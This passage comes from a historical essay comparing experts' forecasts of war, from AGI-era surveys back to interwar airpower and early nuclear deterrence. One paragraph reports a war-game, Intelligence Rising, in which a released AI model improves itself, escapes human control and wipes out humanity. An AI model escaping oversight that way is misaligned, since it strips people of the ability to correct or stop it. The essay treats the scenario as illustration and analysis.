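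Comparing how CFR's security scholars and its AI researchers answered the question about great-power conflict would be a good test of the critics' claim. CFR asked for people's professions partly to allow such comparisons, but the breakdown that Brandt and Segal discuss is by age. None of the three organisations reports separate answers from China specialists either, though they are best placed to judge how Beijing would react to an American lead. Asking both China specialists and AI researchers about AGI and preventive war would be more useful than polling another large mixed sample.

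### A world war within ten years

The Atlantic Council's surveys are the evidence hardest to reconcile with the idea that security experts expect the long peace to continue. *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40 percent of 357 respondents surveyed in late 2024 expected another world war by 2035, meaning a multifront conflict among great powers. *450 "Experts" Predict What The World Will Be Like In 2036* (Felton) reports a figure of 41.2 percent in the newest round, a year later. Over three rounds, the share who expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within a decade rose from 50 to 65 to 70 percent.

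No two great powers have fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. Someone who extended that record would not expect a world war by 2036, so these respondents must be relying on something else, and it doesn't seem to be AI. Among those who expected a world war in the newest round, 43 percent thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25 percent in Eastern Europe and 13 percent in the Middle East. More than half of all respondents thought AI's effect on global affairs would be positive on balance. In the formula for P(war), they have a high w0, the chance of war without a technology shock. They can hardly be underrating the danger of war as a whole, though they could still be underrating what AI would add to it.

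The 41 percent figure is the share of respondents who answered yes, not the probability of war. If every respondent had put the chance at 30 percent, all would have answered no, and if every respondent had put it at 55 percent, all would have answered yes. In 2024, Philip Zelikow, a historian and former US diplomat whom Aylward and colleagues cite, put the probability of "worldwide warfare" at 20 to 30 percent, an alarming estimate that would still count as a "no".

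The answers can also change quickly. In the 2024 round, 48 percent of respondents expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. A year later only 22 percent did, even though the share expecting a world war had barely moved. At least 19 percent of the newest group must have expected a war among great powers in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist who commented on the results, thought people might have become less worried that Russia would use one in Ukraine. The two rounds also had different respondents, which may explain some of the change.

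The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) drew its sample from the Council's own network. The sample included 231 American citizens and one Chinese citizen, and about three-quarters of respondents were over 50. Peter Engelke writes in the introduction that the volume's main purpose is to provoke deeper thought about the future, which he considers impossible to predict. Many respondents were also answering outside their field. A majority expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036, and two of the Council's economics staff replied that this majority was "very likely wrong". Expertise also does not guarantee accurate political forecasts.

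### What forecasters say about war

People who worry about catastrophic risks, including risks from AI, have published estimates of the probability of great-power war. One of the best known is explicitly an extrapolation from past wars.

The estimate starts from a historical rate of about two great-power wars per century, or a 2 percent chance each year. If that rate had still applied after 1945, the chance of seeing no such war through 2022 would have been 0.98^77, or about 21 percent. So the long peace could have been luck, but it is also some evidence that war has become less likely. The analyst began with 65 percent confidence that the old rate still held and 35 percent that something, such as nuclear deterrence or trade, had made peace more durable. After updating on 77 years without a great-power war, the analyst put 35 percent on the old rate and 65 percent on a more durable peace.

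Under the old rate, the chance of at least one great-power war in the next 77 years is 79 percent. The published figures imply a chance of about 27 percent if peace has become more durable. Weighting the two gives:

0.35 × 0.79 + 0.65 × 0.27 ≈ 0.45

The estimate is therefore 45 percent by 2100. It rises to 55 percent if the initial confidence in the old rate is 80 percent, and falls to 35 percent if that confidence is 40 percent. The calculation doesn't include AI, so an AI-focused analyst who objects to forecasting from past wars should object to it at least as strongly as to anything in the IST survey.

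Five experienced forecasters discussed the chance of a great-power war and estimated it at 23.5 percent. They considered how nuclear weapons had changed incentives, what might cause a war, such as AI or climate change, and how likely particular wars were, such as one over Taiwan. They also put the chance of a war at least as bad as World War II at 25 percent. If that question covered only wars between great powers, the two estimates would contradict each other, because a great-power war of that size can't be likelier than a great-power war of any size. The forecasters said they weren't sure whether it did. Wording can confuse even experienced forecasters, so small differences between surveys don't mean much.

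The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* comes closer than either of these estimates to isolating the effect of AGI. Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and submit probabilities. By November 2024, 36 forecasters had answered this question, with a median of 10 percent and a mean of 13.5 percent.

At the old rate of 2 percent a year, the chance of a great-power war in five years is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent. The Metaculus median for a world war is almost the same, at 10 percent, but most great-power wars have not been world wars, so it implies a more dangerous period than the old rate does. It is also well above the roughly 2 percent that the durable-peace figures imply for five years. The forecasters gave something like w1 in the formula but did not give w0, the chance of war in five years in which AGI does not arrive. Without their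 estimate of w0, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to AGI.

| Who answered | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 357 strategists, late 2024 (Aylward and colleagues) | World war | By 2035 | 40% said yes |
| 447 strategists, late 2025 (Felton) | World war | Ten years | 41.2% said yes |
| One analyst, using the record to 2022 | Great-power war | By 2100 | 45% chance |
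| Five forecasters, in response to that analyst | Great-power war | By 2100 | 23.5% chance |
| 36 forecasters, November 2024 (Metaculus) | World war | Up to five years after AGI | 10% median chance |

The forecasts in the table cover such different periods that comparing them directly is misleading. Spread evenly over the years, a 45 percent chance by 2100 is 7 or 8 percent per decade, and a 23.5 percent chance is 3 or 4 percent. Taken literally, a strategist who told the Atlantic Council that there would be a world war within ten years was putting the chance above 50 percent. Some probably meant only that the danger was serious. Even so, around two-fifths of the Council's respondents sound far more worried about the next decade than the forecasters do, and the complaint against security experts would lead us to expect the opposite.

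### Playing through an AGI crisis

People's decisions may not match the expectations they report in surveys. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a simulation in which teams compete to build AGI. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers.

About an hour in, with the game set in 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The teams kept racing, and nobody spent anything on safety research in the turn that brought human-level AI within reach. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. Although the great-power war that had seemed close never broke out, the model improved itself, escaped human control and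 wiped out humanity.

The game illustrates how a crisis might unfold, but it is weak evidence of how officials would act. TIME does not separate the officials' choices from those of the AI researchers who played alongside them. The nonprofit that runs the game also wrote into the rules its own view that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. Ross Gruetzemacher, the moderator, wanted players to leave with a "visceral sense" of how quickly things could go wrong.

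Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, met in the White House Situation Room and played out moves that America and China might make against each other. Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended. At least some senior security officials were therefore thinking about a break with the past before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, or at about the same time. Their successors seem to have been more sceptical. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until August 2025, said most people in the administration thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was overblown.

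## The historical record on airpower

It may take years to learn whether the officials who doubt an intelligence explosion are right, but we can already check what earlier officials predicted about aircraft. Between the world wars, officers and ministers made many such forecasts, some with numbers, and the Second World War tested most of them. Security specialists made serious mistakes in both directions. Air staffs and politicians expected bombers to wreck a country within weeks, while many admirals thought aircraft could do little to a battleship that was moving and firing back.

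### From undefended cities to quick surrender

The Italian general Giulio Douhet made the boldest case for the bomber. Douhet, in *The Command of the Air*, first published in 1921, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The sky is too big to guard. Bombers can come from any direction, so a defender will never have enough fighters or guns in the right place.
2. The side that strikes first can therefore destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground, along with the factories that make them.
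3. It can then bomb cities at will with explosives, incendiaries and gas.
4. Civilians will panic and force their government to make peace, perhaps before its army has finished mobilising.

Douhet wanted countries to spend their money on bombers and use armies and navies only for defense. The first three steps of his argument are about machines, but the fourth is about crowds and governments, and he had very little evidence for it.

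Hugh Trenchard, who commanded British bombers in France in 1918 and led the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, independently reached a view similar to Douhet's. He preferred to bomb factories, railways and docks, and expected the workers' morale to collapse before the buildings were destroyed. He wrote in 1919 that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed its material effect by twenty to one, though nobody had measured this ratio. In the United States, Brigadier General William Mitchell argued that attacks on a country's "vital centres" would make wars short, and that a few gas bombs might be enough to empty a city.

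The historian Tami Davis Biddle argues in *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (2002) that British and American airmen read the thin evidence from the First World War as support for what they already expected. British airmen also had a reason to expect that bombers could win a war alone, because this was a strong argument for keeping the new RAF independent when the army and navy wanted their aircraft back.

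Politicians believed much the same. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and then the second-ranking member of the government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so defending a large town meant searching tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air, often full of cloud. A box of air 20,000 feet high and five miles on each side holds about 100 cubic miles. Baldwin said no expert in Europe would claim that a defender could carry out such a search, and that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own.

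Baldwin made his claim to argue for disarmament, but it could also support very different policies. In Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019), the historian Brett Holman describes a later debate in which both sides accepted the claim as true. Baldwin used it to justify matching other countries' air forces, while the Labour opposition used it to argue that air forces were futile.

### Fifty casualties per ton

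British planners had to turn this fear into numbers of hospital beds and coffins. Richard Titmuss explained how they did so in the official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), starting with the chapter *The Expected Attack*. They multiplied the weight of bombs they expected by the number of casualties per ton, which they took from sixteen German night raids on London in 1917–18. Those raids killed 270 people and injured 818, and the Air Staff (the RAF's headquarters) thought the Germans had dropped 21 tons of bombs:

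(270 + 818) ÷ 21 ≈ 52

The Air Staff rounded this to fifty casualties per ton and assumed that a third of them would die. In *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss lists the faults in the figure. The official history of the air war later put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a crush at a shelter caused another 28. Correcting for these gives:

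(1,088 − 158) ÷ 24.5 ≈ 38

Even this lower figure rested on very few raids. Two of them, which dropped a total of seven and a half tons of bombs, accounted for more than 40 percent of the casualties. Nationwide, German bombing in the First World War caused 4,820 casualties with about 300 tons of bombs, or sixteen per ton.

The multiplier stayed at fifty for well over a decade while the expected weight of attack kept rising. The last column of the table below shows the product of the two.

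| Date of estimate | Expected bombs per day | Casualties per day at fifty per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons | 3,750 |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, then fewer | 5,000 on the first day |
| 1934 | Up to 150 tons | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 tons | 32,200 |
| 1939 | 700 tons | 35,000 |

The Air Staff prepared its 1937 estimate with some care. It started from 1,710 German bombers able to carry 2,250 tons a day, took off a third for bombs that would fall on France, and cut the remainder by more than half to allow for weather, defences and losses. But it warned that the Germans might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours, which meant 175,000 casualties at fifty per ton.

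In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, the body that coordinated British war planning, assumed that an attack would last sixty days, killing 600,000 people and injuring 1.2 million. Titmuss does not give the tonnage behind this total, but 600 tons a day would produce it exactly:

600 tons × 60 days × 50 casualties = 1,800,000

By then most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the multiplier of fifty came from. They were using the Air Staff's rough guess about London to plan the number of graves. A constant multiplier also failed to account for the obvious fact that people leave a city under bombardment, so later bombs hit fewer of them.

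### What the bombs did

Germany did not attack London until September 1940, a year into the war. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss puts the weight of bombs that fell on the United Kingdom during the whole war at about 71,000 metric tons. They killed about 60,000 civilians and injured 235,000. If the planners had known the exact tonnage in advance, their multiplier would still have given:

71,000 × 50 = 3,550,000 casualties

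That is twelve times the real total. The comparison is a little unfair, because many bombs fell outside the crowded areas the Air Staff's figure was meant for. But even in night raids on London and other large cities, a ton of high explosive caused only fifteen to twenty casualties. The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed around 600,000 civilians in all of Europe during the war, as many as British planners had expected to die in Britain alone in two months.

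Precautions saved some lives, so the warnings may have proved wrong partly because people acted on them. Titmuss gives some of the credit to shelters and evacuation, and some to Germany's failure to attack at the outbreak of war. He also blames the false alarm on poor research and an exaggerated idea of German strength.

The planners prepared for many more deaths than occurred, with the Ministry of Health sending out a million burial forms in April 1939. But they overlooked homelessness, and its scale took the authorities by surprise. On average, a ton of high explosive in a built-up area drove eighty people from their homes temporarily and another thirty-five permanently. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, at least for a time.

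Later raids did reach the death rates that planners had feared. In March 1945 American bombers dropped about 1,665 tons of bombs, mostly incendiaries, on the wooden houses of Tokyo and killed at least 80,000 people in one night. That is nearly fifty deaths per ton, about three times what the Air Staff had assumed for London. Winston Churchill had warned Parliament in 1934 that incendiary bombs were the most dangerous form of air attack. Yet Japan fought on for five more months, until after the atomic bombings and the Soviet declaration of war. Germany, which took far more bombs than Britain, fought until Allied armies had overrun most of it. Douhet was right that bombers could burn cities, but wrong that this would lead to a quick surrender.

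### What the forecasters missed

Baldwin was right that the sky was too big to patrol, as long as defenders had to search for bombers by eye and ear. In February 1935 the physicist Robert Watson-Watt showed that radio waves reflected from an aircraft could reveal its presence miles away. Hugh Dowding, who had overseen RAF research and took charge of Fighter Command in 1936, linked the new radar stations by telephone to control rooms that told fighter pilots where to go, so defenders no longer had to patrol the whole sky. Many bombers still got through, but Germany lost so many in daylight in the summer of 1940 that it switched to attacking by night.

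Baldwin could hardly have foreseen radar in 1932, but the Air Staff was slow to accept what it meant. At the end of 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister coordinating defence, argued that the RAF's first job was to stop Germany from winning quickly, and pressed for more fighters and fewer bombers. The Air Staff objected, but Inskip, a lawyer with no background in air warfare, judged this question better than the professionals did.

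Forecasters also assumed that crews would hit what they aimed at. By 1939 the Air Ministry thought that 27 bombers flying at 20,000 feet could put all their bombs inside a square with sides a quarter of a mile long. In 1941 a British civil servant, David Butt, examined photographs taken on RAF night raids. Of the crews who reported attacking their target, only about a third had come within five miles of it. A circle of that radius covers more than 1,200 times the area of the Air Ministry's square. Daylight raids were more accurate, but without fighter escorts their losses were often too heavy for them to continue.

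The worst forecasts were about how people would behave. In 1938 a group of eminent London psychiatrists warned that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on official figures meant three to four million cases in six months. Government officials also prepared for panic. In 1931 they considered a police cordon around London, and in 1937–38 they discussed bringing in some 17,000 troops to control crowds.

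Titmuss reports in *Argument of Strain* that fewer people went to hospitals and clinics with neurotic illnesses during the raids, and suicides fell. Workers whose homes became permanently uninhabitable missed about six days of work on average. Half a million fewer people left Greater London during the bombing than had left around the outbreak of war, when no bombs were falling.

Later historians have questioned how well hospital figures measure distress. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* (Jones, Woolven and colleagues) found little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose, but noted that civilians had little to gain from going to hospital and that strain may have appeared as stomach trouble and other physical complaints. *Rethinking civilian neuroses in the Second World War* (Croft, 2016) has also reopened the question. People may have suffered much more than Titmuss thought.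 But Douhet's theory depended on civilians stopping work and demanding peace, and they did neither.

Better evidence was available before the war. At the end of 1938 the Home Office raised its multiplier to 72 casualties per ton, based on a few days of exceptionally deadly raids on Barcelona during the Spanish Civil War. About six months later it received figures for nearly the whole bombing of the city, which showed 17.2 casualties per ton, almost exactly the rate London later experienced. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that the war there had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness. Titmuss could not establish whether all the planners who needed the casualty figures ever saw them.

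### Aircraft against battleships

Naval officers mostly made the opposite error. In July 1921 Mitchell's airmen bombed the *Ostfriesland*, a German battleship that the United States had received after the First World War. Smaller bombs did limited damage on the first day. On the second day the airmen dropped 2,000-pound bombs, several of which exploded in the water close to the hull, and the ship sank in little more than twenty minutes.

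Mitchell said the battleship was obsolete. Navy officers replied that the *Ostfriesland* had been at anchor, with no crew to fire guns or stop leaks, and that Mitchell had broken the agreed rules, which allowed inspectors aboard between attacks. The test proved that a bomb could sink a battleship, but it did not show whether aircraft could hit one that was dodging and shooting. A board of senior army and navy officers decided that the battleship was still the backbone of the fleet, but admitted that aircraft could carry bombs big enough to sink any ship afloat. In 1924 the Navy tested bombs and torpedoes on the unfinished battleship *Washington*, which stayed afloat until other battleships sank it with gunfire.

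A British committee chaired by Inskip considered in 1936 whether aircraft had made battleships obsolete. It reasoned that Britain would waste money if it kept building battleships and the airmen were right, but could lose the empire if it stopped and they were wrong. This was a reasonable argument for keeping some battleships, but not for sending them out without fighters.

Some of the best forecasts came from inside navies. The American admiral William Sims testified in 1925 that the fast aircraft carrier would be the capital ship of the future, the ship on which a fleet's strength depends. In a 1929 exercise, Joseph Reeves sent the carrier *Saratoga* ahead of the fleet to make a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal. In another exercise, on a Sunday morning in February 1932, Harry Yarnell used two carriers to surprise the defenders of Pearl Harbor. British naval officers had worked on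 plans for an air attack on the Italian fleet at Taranto well before they carried one out.

In that attack, in November 1940, twenty-one slow biplanes from the carrier *Illustrious* put three of Italy's six battleships out of action for the loss of two aircraft. At the end of November 1941, the programme for the US Army–Navy football game still carried a photograph of the battleship *Arizona* with a caption noting that bombs had never sunk a battleship. Eight days later, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor, sinking four battleships, including the *Arizona*, and damaging four more.

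Three days after Pearl Harbor, Japanese bombers and torpedo planes sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya while both ships were under way and firing back. A sceptic could no longer dismiss the earlier attacks on the grounds that the ships had been in port. The British commander, Admiral Tom Phillips, had long believed that well-armed ships could fight off aircraft, and had sailed without fighter cover. The attackers flew from bases farther away than he thought torpedo planes could reach. About 840 men died, including Phillips, and the Japanese lost only a handful of aircraft.

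Mitchell correctly predicted that the battleship would be replaced, but he was wrong about what would replace it. He thought carriers were too vulnerable to be of much use. When he predicted in the 1920s that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor from the air, he expected the bombers to fly from a nearby island. Torpedo planes and dive bombers were also much better at hitting moving ships than the high-level bombers he favoured. Sims and Reeves had a clearer idea of how aircraft would change naval war, perhaps because they had to work out how a fleet would use them.

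### Fear of bombing in 1938

In September 1938 Hitler threatened to invade Czechoslovakia unless it gave up the Sudetenland, a mostly German-speaking border region. Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany have it. British officials expected German bombers to open any war with a "knock-out blow" against London, and historians disagree about how much that fear affected the decision.

Uri Bialer argued that fear of bombing mattered a great deal in a 1980 book that Holman reviewed in Airminded's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005). Bialer found that ministers and officials largely shared the public's terror. The RAF got priority over the army, and even the army was to spend more on anti-aircraft guns than on troops to fight in Europe. By the time of Munich, years of warnings had narrowed what ministers felt able to do. Cabinet minutes provide some direct evidence of this. On September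 24, 1938, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told colleagues that he had just flown over London, had imagined a German bomber on the same course, and did not feel able to justify a war now to prevent one later.

A. J. P. Taylor disagreed, according to Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*. Taylor thought Chamberlain acted out of concern for the rights of German speakers in Czechoslovakia, not from military weakness or fear of air attack. Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue instead, in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, that British leaders expected to have to fight Germany eventually and wanted to delay until they had rearmed.

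The fear of German bombing was greater than the facts justified. German bombers would have had to fly from Germany, since France and the Low Countries were still free, and the German general planning air operations against Britain reported in September 1938 that his force could not deliver a decisive blow. According to the Bomber Command Museum of Canada, the commander of Britain's own bombers, Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, told Chamberlain just before the crisis that his force was virtually useless. His forecast was accurate, and it was another reason not to fight.

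Bialer's case is strongest on how Britain spent its defence money. Fear of bombing was probably one of several motives for the Munich agreement, and it was not enough to keep Britain out of war. In March 1939 the Air Ministry expected a heavier attack than it had in 1937, yet Britain declared war that September. By then Britain had many more modern fighters and a working chain of radar stations, and Hitler had broken the Munich agreement. An exaggerated forecast may have helped to postpone the war. Whether the delay was a good thing is disputed, since Churchill thought Britain and its potential allies would have been better placed to stop Hitler in 1938.

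### Capability, conduct and war

| Forecast | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders cannot stop bombers (Baldwin, 1932) | Capability | Too strong once radar guided fighters |
| Fifty to 72 casualties per ton | Capability | Roughly three to four times too high for British cities |
| Aircraft cannot sink a moving, defended battleship | Capability | False by 1941 |
| Carriers will become the capital ships (Sims, 1925) | Conduct | True |
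| Bombing cities will force a quick surrender (Douhet, 1921) | Conduct | False in Britain, Germany and Japan |
| Fear of the air will do more to drive rearmament than to deter war (Baldwin, 1932) | War | Britain rearmed; fear may have delayed war but did not prevent it |

The accuracy of the capability forecasts changed over time. An admiral who doubted in 1921 that aircraft could sink a defended battleship was right for some years, but wrong to keep doubting it after aircraft, torpedoes and carriers had improved. Baldwin's claim became less accurate because air defence improved faster than he expected.

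Few of these forecasters said whether aircraft would make war more likely. Baldwin came closest when he told the Commons that fear might put people off war but was "much more likely" to make them want more arms. Britain did rearm in the air, partly out of fear, but much of the money went on fighters and radar, which helped to make the knock-out blow impossible.

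## The historical record on nuclear weapons

On August 6, 1945, one American aircraft dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and killed at least 66,000 people almost at once. The interwar forecast that bombers could ruin a country within days had been wrong in 1939, but it was now plausible.

Physicists, military officers, officials and a few academics made predictions about the atomic bomb. The physicists were mostly the best judges of what it could do and how soon the Soviet Union would build one. They were worse at predicting what governments would do with it, and an economist and a naval theorist gave the most accurate early account of that.

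### Forecasts before Hiroshima

Physicists disagreed at first about whether nuclear energy could be put to use. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea. A newspaper report of his speech bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, recount that Szilard saw the flaw in Rutherford's view while crossing a road. If each splitting atom released neutrons (uncharged particles) that split further atoms, the process would sustain itself. Szilard patented this chain reaction in secret, years before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split.

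In 1939, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had good reason to doubt that an atomic bomb was practical. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the light form that a bomb needs, and Bohr thought that separating enough of it would mean turning a whole country into a factory. The physicist Edward Teller recalled that Bohr, after learning of the huge American plants, said the Americans had done just that.

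Two refugee physicists in Britain were right that an atomic bomb was possible, but they greatly underestimated how much uranium it would need. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, put the critical size, the amount of uranium-235 that explodes on its own, at about one pound. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 140 pounds of enriched uranium. They expected an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, while the Hiroshima explosion was equal to about 14,000 tons of TNT. Their paper persuaded the British government to look into building a bomb.

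Frisch and Peierls also forecast how states would respond to the bomb, describing nuclear deterrence five years before Hiroshima. They wrote that no shelter would work on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb would be a counter-threat with a similar one, and Britain should start production even if it never meant to attack. They made this argument despite saying that they did not feel competent to discuss the bomb's strategic value.

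The best-known doubter was Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff. In the spring of 1945 he told Harry Truman that the bomb would never go off, and added that he spoke as an expert in explosives. His experience was with chemical explosives, which work on a different principle. But even the people who built the bomb were unsure how powerful it would be. Before the first test in July 1945, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory bet on the size of the explosion. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, guessed the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT, and Norman Ramsey guessed zero. Isidor Rabi won with a guess of 18,000 tons, which was still slightly too low.

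By 1944 some of the physicists were forecasting the bomb's political effects. That year Bohr met separately with Churchill and Roosevelt and urged them to tell Stalin about the project before using the bomb, arguing that the secret would not keep and that a surprise would start an arms race. Churchill reacted with hostility, and in September the two leaders agreed to have Bohr investigated. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), by seven scientists at the University of Chicago including Szilard, proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Its conclusions, reprinted in La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*, predicted that the American monopoly would last at most a few years and that an arms race was certain without international control. Both forecasts came true, although the scientists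 disclaimed any authority on national or international policy in the preamble.

### How Viner and Brodie derived deterrence

In November 1945 Oppenheimer called the bomb a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Many of his colleagues agreed. If they were right, every government with the bomb would have a reason to strike before its rivals did.

That same month Jacob Viner, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave a lecture on *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations* (reprinted in 2024). His two most important premises, which appear in an outline on Stanford University's website, were that atomic bombs are not much use against other atomic bombs and that governments would avoid keeping all of theirs in one place. A country that lost its cities could therefore still destroy the attacker's. Viner asked what difference it would make if one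 country lost its cities at nine in the morning and the other at noon. He concluded that the bomb would discourage war and that peace would depend on diplomacy between the great powers.

Bernard Brodie, a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale, switched from studying sea power to studying the atomic bomb within days of Hiroshima, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013). By February 1946 he had edited a draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) and written its two chapters on the bomb and military policy. Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had a copy.

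Brodie argued that ten atomic bombs would put New York out of action and that one would be enough for a smaller city. A defence would therefore have to be nearly perfect, and none ever had been. On Britain's best day against the V-1 flying bomb in 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of 101, and the other four reached London. If those four had been atomic bombs, Brodie wrote, the survivors would not have considered the record good. Distance gave little protection either, because a bomber carrying one atomic bomb could make a one-way trip. A B-29 had just flown almost 8,200 miles nonstop from Guam to Washington.

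If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either country's economy, a side with 6,000 would be barely safer than a side with 2,000.

Brodie's argument up to this point matched Oppenheimer's, but he pointed out that Oppenheimer had silently assumed the attacker need not fear retaliation. A state that expected to lose its own cities soon after destroying the enemy's would gain nothing worth having, even if it won the war. A good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attacker, as long as the attacker could see that chance beforehand. The military had existed to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

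Brodie's forecast was conditional. He thought that a bomb that a state could use without fear of retaliation would encourage aggression, and that the first task was therefore to make sure American forces could hit back even after the cities and factories that supplied them were destroyed.

Brodie also accused military officers of much the same mistake that AI-focused analysts now see in security specialists. In October 1945 Admiral Chester Nimitz had said that, so far, people had always found a counter-weapon or defence against every new weapon. President Truman told Congress something similar, and a Canadian general thought the means of countering the bomb were already in sight. Brodie replied that these men were relying on military history, in which officers were generally not expert, and had misread it. Most so-called "answers" to weapons had only made them somewhat less effective. The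 British had entered the war thinking they had solved the problem of submarines, which then sank 23 million tons of shipping. Brodie thought that with an explosive millions of times more powerful by weight, past experience of how armies had adjusted might as well be discarded.

A security specialist recognised this structural break within months, helped by a good knowledge of history. But he was not typical. Frederick Dunn, who ran Brodie's institute at Yale, wrote in the book's introduction that most political analysts had gone quiet on the subject after some fanciful speculation. Viner and Brodie's success is poor evidence about the average specialist, since people still read them largely because they were right.

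Brodie's own forecasts had flaws, as even an admirer who calls nobody more prescient concedes (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). He thought it unlikely that bombs would become enormously more powerful, partly because after forty years of using TNT, the most that anyone had put into a single bomb was about six tons. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device with the force of about ten million tons of TNT, some 500 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. On this point Brodie had extrapolated from older explosives, much as the officers had from older defences.

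Brodie also expected any major war between nuclear powers to become nuclear early, because a fear strong enough to keep both sides from using the bomb should have kept them from going to war at all. In 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir, and neither used them. His forecast remains untested in a larger war.

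William Borden, whom The New York Review of Books describes as a young lawyer just back from war service in Europe, published *There Will Be No Time* in November 1946. According to a 1946 Kirkus review, he thought cities and industry were obsolete as targets because an atomic war would be over before factories mattered. He thought the side that destroyed the other's forces and stockpile would win. Borden wanted the United States to disperse its people and forces, spy intensively and build Arctic defences with Canada. He expected a dictatorship to start an atomic war against America if the world stayed as chaotic as it was.

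Borden's book was in one way a better forecast of military planning than Brodie's, because both superpowers later aimed a large share of their weapons at each other's missiles, bomber bases and command posts. But the war Borden expected has not come. If Brodie was right, the main reason is that neither side could be confident of destroying enough of the other's weapons.

### Just another bomb

Alexander de Seversky, an aircraft designer and popular writer on air power, visited Hiroshima and Nagasaki after the war and told reporters that flimsy buildings explained much of the damage. Time reported him as saying that in an American city of steel and concrete, the bomb would have done no more harm than ten tons of TNT. Hump Express, a US Army newspaper, quoted his warning against "wild theories" and his view that the bomb's effect had been mainly psychological.

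Simple arithmetic counts against the ten-ton comparison. The radius that a bomb destroys grows with the cube root of its energy, a rule that sceptics liked to cite because it makes one large bomb less efficient than many small ones. For the Hiroshima bomb and a ten-ton bomb, the ratio of the radii is:

(14,000 ÷ 10)^(1/3) ≈ 11

The area destroyed grows with the square of the radius, so the atomic bomb should destroy about 125 times as much ground. Stronger buildings would reduce the damage from both bombs but could hardly eliminate a difference that large.

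Some officers in the Army Air Forces said that two days of ordinary bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. Brodie agreed, but pointed out that this would have taken at least 500 bombers, and that 500 bombers with atomic bombs could destroy 500 cities like Hiroshima. In October 1949, when the Navy and the Air Force were fighting over money, naval officer Eugene Tatom told Congress that a person in ordinary clothes could stand at one end of a runway at Washington's National Airport while an atomic bomb exploded at the other, and escape serious injury. The runway was well under two miles long, and by Brodie's account, blast and some burning had reached everything within two miles at Hiroshima.

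Some in the military took the bomb more seriously. *Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security*, a statement of War Department thinking, called for putting key headquarters and military stockpiles underground. It also held that the country would still need armies, navies and air forces, and the Korean War soon showed that it did.

The most careful sceptic was a physicist. Patrick Blackett, who won the Nobel Prize in 1948, had also served as a naval officer and advised Britain's armed forces on tactics during the war. A book he published that year argued, in the words of The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), that atomic bombs were "not an altogether different order of weapon". Torrey (1949), in *Letter on Blackett's Book*, quotes the central calculation:

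1. The Allies dropped 1.3 million tons of ordinary bombs on Germany without a decisive result.
2. About 400 improved atomic bombs would do the same material damage, so each is worth about 3,250 tons of ordinary bombs.
3. The number of bombs needed rises with a country's area and population, and the Soviet Union is far larger than Germany was.
4. Decisive results in a war between America and Russia would therefore take thousands of atomic bombs.

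Volta Torrey objected to nearly every step of Blackett's argument. Torrey was a journalist who had helped write the American survey of wartime bombing from which Blackett took his data. The survey had concluded that Allied air power was decisive. Ten plants had made 80 percent of Germany's aviation fuel, so an attacker who knew where to aim would have needed far fewer bombs. Torrey added that an elephant is much bigger than a mouse but still has one brain and one heart. He also thought Blackett had treated people like atoms, which behave tomorrow as they did yesterday.

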